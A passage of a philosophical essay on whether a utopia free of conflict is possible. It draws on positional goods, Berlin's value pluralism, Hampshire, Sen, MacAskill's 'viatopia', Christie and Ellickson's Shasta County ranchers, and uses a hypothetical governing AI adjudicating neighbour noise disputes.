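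Hirsch never gave a short definition of positional goods, and economists and philosophers now use the term in several ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's original idea as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. The supply can be fixed for different reasons. Nobody can make more Old Master paintings. A status symbol stops conferring status once everyone owns one. An undiscovered beach stops being undiscovered when enough people find it, even if the beach itself hasn't changed.

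When too many people want a positional good, they may crowd in and spoil it, as when one new suburb cuts another off from the countryside. They may bid against each other, so that the richest get it. Or, if the good is an attractive job, employers may demand longer and longer training. Suppose 100 people compete to lead an orchestra, and each trains for an extra year to overtake the others. If they all improve equally, the same person wins after they have trained for 100 extra years between them. The audience may hear better music, but the extra training doesn't help choose a leader. A governing AI could limit the contest so that everyone skipped the extra year and the same person won, but the other 99 people would still be disappointed.

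Not every limit is permanent. Tyssedal points out that a new road can relieve congestion and rewilding can create more nature. He also corrects Hirsch's description of the competition as a zero-sum game, because if supply is only nearly fixed, one person can sometimes gain without another losing.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a civilisation whose machines do every job better than people can. Food, medicine and housing would cost almost nothing, but people could still compete for rank, since only one person can have the highest. Bostrom also warns that unchecked population growth could bring ordinary scarcity back. Even if a civilisation spread through space in every direction, its volume would grow at most with the cube of time, so a population that kept doubling would eventually outgrow it. Keeping everyone rich would therefore require limiting the number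 of new people, which would frustrate those who wanted very large families.

People could compete on many ladders, so someone who ranks low as a drummer might rank high as a gardener. This helps those who care about being good at something in particular, but not those who want to be admired more than everyone else overall. A defender of utopia might call that last wish illegitimate because it requires others to have less. Even without contests for rank, two sisters might each want to raise their children in the house where they grew up. As with the holy hill, a copy wouldn't satisfy either of them, and neither sister wants to beat the other or tell her how to live. The second premise is true if even one conflict like this remains.

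### Values that exclude each other

Scarcity may not be the only obstacle to an ideal society. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued that some of the things people value most are incompatible by nature. Reason's *Conflict of Visions*, a review of Berlin's essays, lists three assumptions that Berlin saw behind most Western political thought: every moral or political question has one true answer, people can in principle discover it, and all the answers are compatible. Utopias depend on the third assumption, since a perfect society would have to put all the answers into practice at once.

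In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin argues that ultimate values can conflict. Complete freedom for the strong leaves the weak without a decent life, and protecting the weak means restricting the strong. Rigorous justice leaves no room for mercy. He thought such clashes could occur between cultures, between two people or within one person, without either value being false. He therefore called a whole in which all good things coexist unattainable and "conceptually incoherent". In *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* (1996), he wrote that if ultimate values are incompatible, nobody can even conceive of a world that combines them all.

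Suppose the residents' rule is that drumming stops at nine, and Ana asks to play until ten on the night of her brother's funeral. The judge can either treat her like every other drummer or show her mercy. An AI judge couldn't do both, even with more data about the building. The residents could add an exception for funerals, but the judge would face the same choice when another drummer asked to play late because his marriage had ended.

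Berlin's examples are better evidence that values do conflict than that they must. In a 1994 credo quoted in the magazine Persuasion, he says that knowledge can conflict with happiness, since learning that he had an incurable disease would not make him happier. A cure would remove that conflict. Others would remain, such as whether to tell a friend that her life's work is mediocre. But no list of examples can prove that every possible society would contain such a conflict.

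The argument against utopia requires only the weaker claim that conflicts will remain in any society people could actually build, and positional goods already support that claim. Berlin adds that separating people wouldn't end all conflict. Even alone in a simulated world made to her own wishes, Ana might want both a life of spontaneous music and the discipline that would make her a great drummer, and no AI could give her all of both.

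### Ideals that don't require harmony

The first premise is much easier to doubt. Every player in a chess tournament wants to win and all but one fail, but the tournament can still be good. We judge it by whether the rules are fair, the games are worth playing and the losers can enter again. A society is less voluntary and the stakes are higher, but people can judge it by similar standards.

John Rawls, following David Hume, thought that questions of justice arise when goods are moderately scarce and people make competing claims on them. If everyone had all they wanted, or if they all cared only about the same goal, they would not need principles for dividing things fairly. A society without competing claims would therefore not be perfectly just in Rawls's sense, because questions of justice would not arise in it.

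The philosopher Stuart Hampshire went further in *Justice Is Conflict* (2000). He thought people would always disagree about how to live, and that reason would not bring them to one view. But they could share a way of handling the disagreement, which he summed up in the legal maxim "hear the other side". Courts, parliaments and negotiations all apply it. Hampshire thought everybody already understood the practice, because even someone who rejects every liberal value has to weigh one consideration against another when making a difficult personal decision. A governing AI could meet this ideal without finding a rule that pleased both Ana and Ben, as long as it heard them both properly before it decided.

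Being heard is little comfort to people who lose every vote. Suppose four musicians share a building with six residents who prefer quiet, and they hold ten votes on matters such as evening hours and the use of the courtyard, with everyone speaking before each vote. If the residents divided differently each time, so that each had an even chance of losing, a given resident would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all ten. But if the musicians are always on one side and the other six on the other, the musicians lose all ten. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, warns of the same problem in a whole civilisation, where a majority could ban things that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly.

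A different voting rule could help, such as giving each resident ten points to divide among the ten votes. If the majority spread its 60 points evenly, with six on each vote, the musicians could win four votes by putting ten points on each. This is only a partial remedy, because the majority might learn to guess which four and outbid them. The case for it also depends on judging that the musicians ought to win sometimes. A resident who wants to run a chainsaw at midnight should lose every vote. To distinguish his complaint from the musicians', an authority needs a standard for judging outcomes, which a fair hearing alone doesn't provide.

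In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen argues that people can recognise one arrangement as more just than another without first describing a perfectly just society, much as they can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. He tells of three children who quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob has no toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks each has a serious claim, and that impartial people might never agree on whose is best. They could still agree that breaking the flute would be worse than giving it to any of the three. Korinek and Balwit's idea of acting on the part of a ranking that people share works the same way.

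If Sen is right, a society can improve for centuries without anyone deciding what a perfect society would be. But a series of improvements can also lead to an arrangement that is hard to change. If the building signs a 30-year contract for panels, it may have no money to replace the wall when a better material appears. People who only compare the next two options can miss this risk, so they also need some idea of which choices to keep open.

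### How far could compromise take people?

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) sets a far more demanding standard than Hampshire or Sen. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "eutopia" has at least 90% of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. By these definitions, a society could be happier and richer than any in history and still fall far short.

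They also give a reason to think that satisfying preferences is not enough. People could design digital minds that served them willingly and never complained. Everyone's wishes would be met, but the arrangement might still be wrong. Farm animals can't protest either, though people slaughter around 200 million chickens a day. The first premise of the argument against utopia therefore seems to leave out something an ideal society needs, as well as requiring too much.

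Abundance may even make disagreement worse. People with very different values now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, Forethought expects people to turn to their final goals, where they agree less. Someone who values pleasure above all might move towards a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left. Someone who values the fulfilment of preferences would consider that a poor life. The essay compares this to two people walking away from the same spot. They are still close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction puts them far apart.

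Trade could make up for much of this. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops dropping litter. Both think the world is better for it. Similarly, people who wanted an ordinary pleasant society could have the Milky Way, while people who wanted as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it hoped for. Sometimes one resource can serve two ideals, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom build a society that has both.

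Two conditions limit these gains. The first is that the parties must want different things. If Annie and Bob both cared most about worship but believed in different gods, they could not agree on a joint act of worship, and each would gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Gains are also limited between groups that each want as many resources as possible, however much they already have, because most of what one receives is lost to the other.

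The other is that nobody makes threats. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat many animals. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably find the world worse than if she had never existed. Ana's threat to drum until three in the morning works the same way, but Ben stands to lose only money and sleep. Forethought warns that if bad things weigh more than good ones, carrying out even a small number of such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Forethought is also unsure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, so an authority might have to impose one.

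MacAskill once thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of its future was less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about trade and agreement led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. These figures are guesses about a distant future and depend on disputed views, such as whether value keeps growing in proportion to resources. They are more a reason for caution than for despair. MacAskill thinks committing to any particular vision today would be a great mistake. He would aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Such a society would probably face little risk of catastrophe, contain many moral views and keep many options open. Its people would still disagree, which would help them find mistakes.

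The argument from conflict therefore defeats one kind of ideal, a society in which nobody legitimately wants anything they can't have. Nozick's many communities, Hampshire's hearings and Sen's comparisons are all compatible with lasting conflict.

### Whose quarrel is it?

A governing AI could also make the opposite mistake and settle disputes that people would have done better to settle themselves. The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie argued in *Conflicts as Property* (1977) that conflicts are valuable and that states and lawyers steal them. A victim of crime loses first to the offender and then to the state, which takes over the case and leaves the victim no part in it. In *Participatory justice*, a chapter of *Limits to Pain* (1981), Christie adds that the wish to solve every conflict may be a cultural prejudice. People can live with a conflict, and taking part in it may matter more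 than solving it.

For Christie, the main loss is the community's chance to work out what its rules should be. Lawyers learn to agree on what is relevant to a case, so they cut out much of what the parties want to talk about. If Ana and Ben argued in front of their neighbours, she might ask why his shifts should decide everyone's evenings, and he might ask why her hobby needed drums. An AI that adjusted the wall overnight would spare them the argument, but the neighbours would never discuss either question. The organisers of the village trial had a similar worry about agents that take part in public life on people's behalf.

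In books such as *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe similarly argues that political conflict can't be eliminated, and that democracy's task is to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. When leaders present a political choice as a technical matter with one reasonable answer, the people who lose have no legitimate way to oppose it, and may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. A governing AI that announced the noise rule as the result of a calculation would invite the same reaction. It could instead publish the rule as a choice that favoured sleepers over drummers, name the politicians who made it and say when residents could next vote to change it.

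Both arguments apply better to some conflicts than to others. Few people would miss a quarrel about a leaking pipe, and after his third night without sleep, Ben may see little value in clarifying norms any further. Christie was writing about crime and Mouffe about politics, where disputes often raise questions that concern other people too, though quarrels between neighbours can also produce something valuable.

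### Cattle in Shasta County

The best evidence comes from ranchers in Shasta County, in northern California. Coase had used a rancher and a farmer to explain how people bargain over legal rights, and the law professor Robert Ellickson went there to see whether real ones did (*Of Coase and Cattle*, 1986). In most of the county, which is "open range", ranchers were generally not liable when their cattle strayed onto unfenced land. But county officials could make ranchers in an area liable by "closing the range" there, and had done so dozens of times since 1945.

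The changes had no apparent effect on how neighbours settled disputes. People managed their cattle the same way under either rule, as Coase's example predicts, but they did so by following their own norms rather than by bargaining. They ignored the law because it was expensive to learn and enforce. Nearly everyone thought that owners should control their animals, whatever the law was. Someone who found a stray cow would telephone its owner, who was expected to apologise and fetch it quickly. Ranchers sometimes fed another person's animal for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never asked for payment.

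They could be generous because they dealt with each other over many things, including water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and expected to go on doing so. Each kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. When the rancher Frank Ellis let his cattle eat several tons of Larry Brennan's hay, worth $300 to $500, Brennan refused Ellis's offer to replace it, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. (Ellickson changed the residents' names.) Residents considered it cold to offer money, so if your goat ate a neighbour's tomatoes, you were supposed to help replant them.

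Personal agents that charged for every disturbance could destroy such an arrangement. Suppose Ben usually puts up with Ana's drumming on her birthday, and she feeds his cat when he is away. If their agents priced both favours and settled the difference each month, neither neighbour would owe the other anything, and they would have less reason to be kind next time. The agents would therefore sometimes do better to leave a favour unsettled.

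Neighbours sometimes used violence to enforce the norms. They first punished an offender with gossip, which worked on people who cared about their reputation. If that failed, they might drive his cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot the animals. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had carried them out, although killing trespassing livestock was a crime. One rancher said he had told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a troublesome bull, and that the official promised to have "deaf ears".

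After Ellis's cattle repeatedly broke onto Doug Heinz's small property, Heinz kept three of them for three months and billed Ellis for their food. Ellis refused to pay, so Heinz sued him for $750. Ellis countersued for $1,500 in damages and $10,000 as punishment, accusing Heinz of shooting two of his cows, which Heinz denied. They settled in Heinz's favour for $300 plus $100 towards his lawyer's fees, and Ellis's insurer paid. Informal norms hadn't helped Heinz because Ellis didn't care what people said about him. Heinz needed a court, though almost everyone around him thought good neighbours didn't sue each other.

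### Help only when someone asks

A governing AI could leave people to settle their own disputes and step in only when someone asked it to. Ana and Ben could argue, trade favours or live with the noise, and either could end the argument by asking for a ruling. Delay often suits one side, so if both had to agree to ask, that person could block the ruling. But letting either of them ask alone also lets one person end a conflict that the other wants to keep working on.

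This answers Christie well enough when the parties are equals. In *Beastly Neighbors* (1993), a review of the book Ellickson developed from his study, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson doubts that people in Shasta County were equals. Established families owned ranches that could be worth more than a million dollars and knew the county officials well. Most of the people with small plots were retired or had moved from cities, and had few allies. Ranchers said that such newcomers didn't understand the "natural working order". When powerful residents define neighbourliness, a norm against going to court protects them from legal action by the people most likely to need the courts.

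The same pressure could weaken a right to call on an AI. Suppose Ben has a right to quiet, but Ana's family has lived in the building for decades, and the other residents would shun him if he asked for a ruling. If being shunned would be as bad for him as losing 100 a month, enforcing his right would leave him with 60 instead of 160. The gain the two can share by bargaining over the panels then rises from 10 to 110. An equal split gives Ana 55 and Ben 115, compared with 5 and 165 if he could complain freely. The threat of shunning leaves Ben 50 a month worse off even though nobody carries it out, and because he never calls on the AI, its records show only an amicable settlement.

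Christie anticipated the objection that strong parties would pressure weak ones. He replied that many crimes take place between equals, and that the discussion would be public and cover every detail of both sides' situations. The people helping the parties reach terms would be ordinary residents without special power, who would have to live with the results. He contrasted this with Rawls's veil of ignorance, since the residents would know exactly whom their decision affected. These conditions would restrain a bully whom the neighbours disliked, but they would do little for Ben if the neighbours sided with Ana, whose family they would also have to live with. Wood and Suzuki (2020), in *Are Conflicts Property?*, find little evidence on how restorative justice, a movement that grew partly from such ideas, can return conflicts to people without reproducing existing inequality.

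Keeping requests for rulings confidential would help hide who complained when many people could have done so. It would work if 50 residents could hear Ana's drums, but not if Ben were the only one who shared a wall with her. The AI could check noise levels in a random sample of flats, whether or not anyone had complained, so that a visit to Ana's flat would not reveal that Ben had. But it would then be acting without being asked, and the more it did so, the fewer disputes people would have left to settle for themselves.

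A reasonable compromise is to make the AI's duty to act depend on the harm and on how easily the weaker party could ask for help. It should act without being asked in cases involving violence, serious threats or the treatment of people who can't speak for themselves. It could leave a disagreement about drums alone as long as Ben could complain without losing his home, his job or his friends. It could not do so if the other party were his landlord and employer, because Ben might then agree to almost any noise and call it his own choice.
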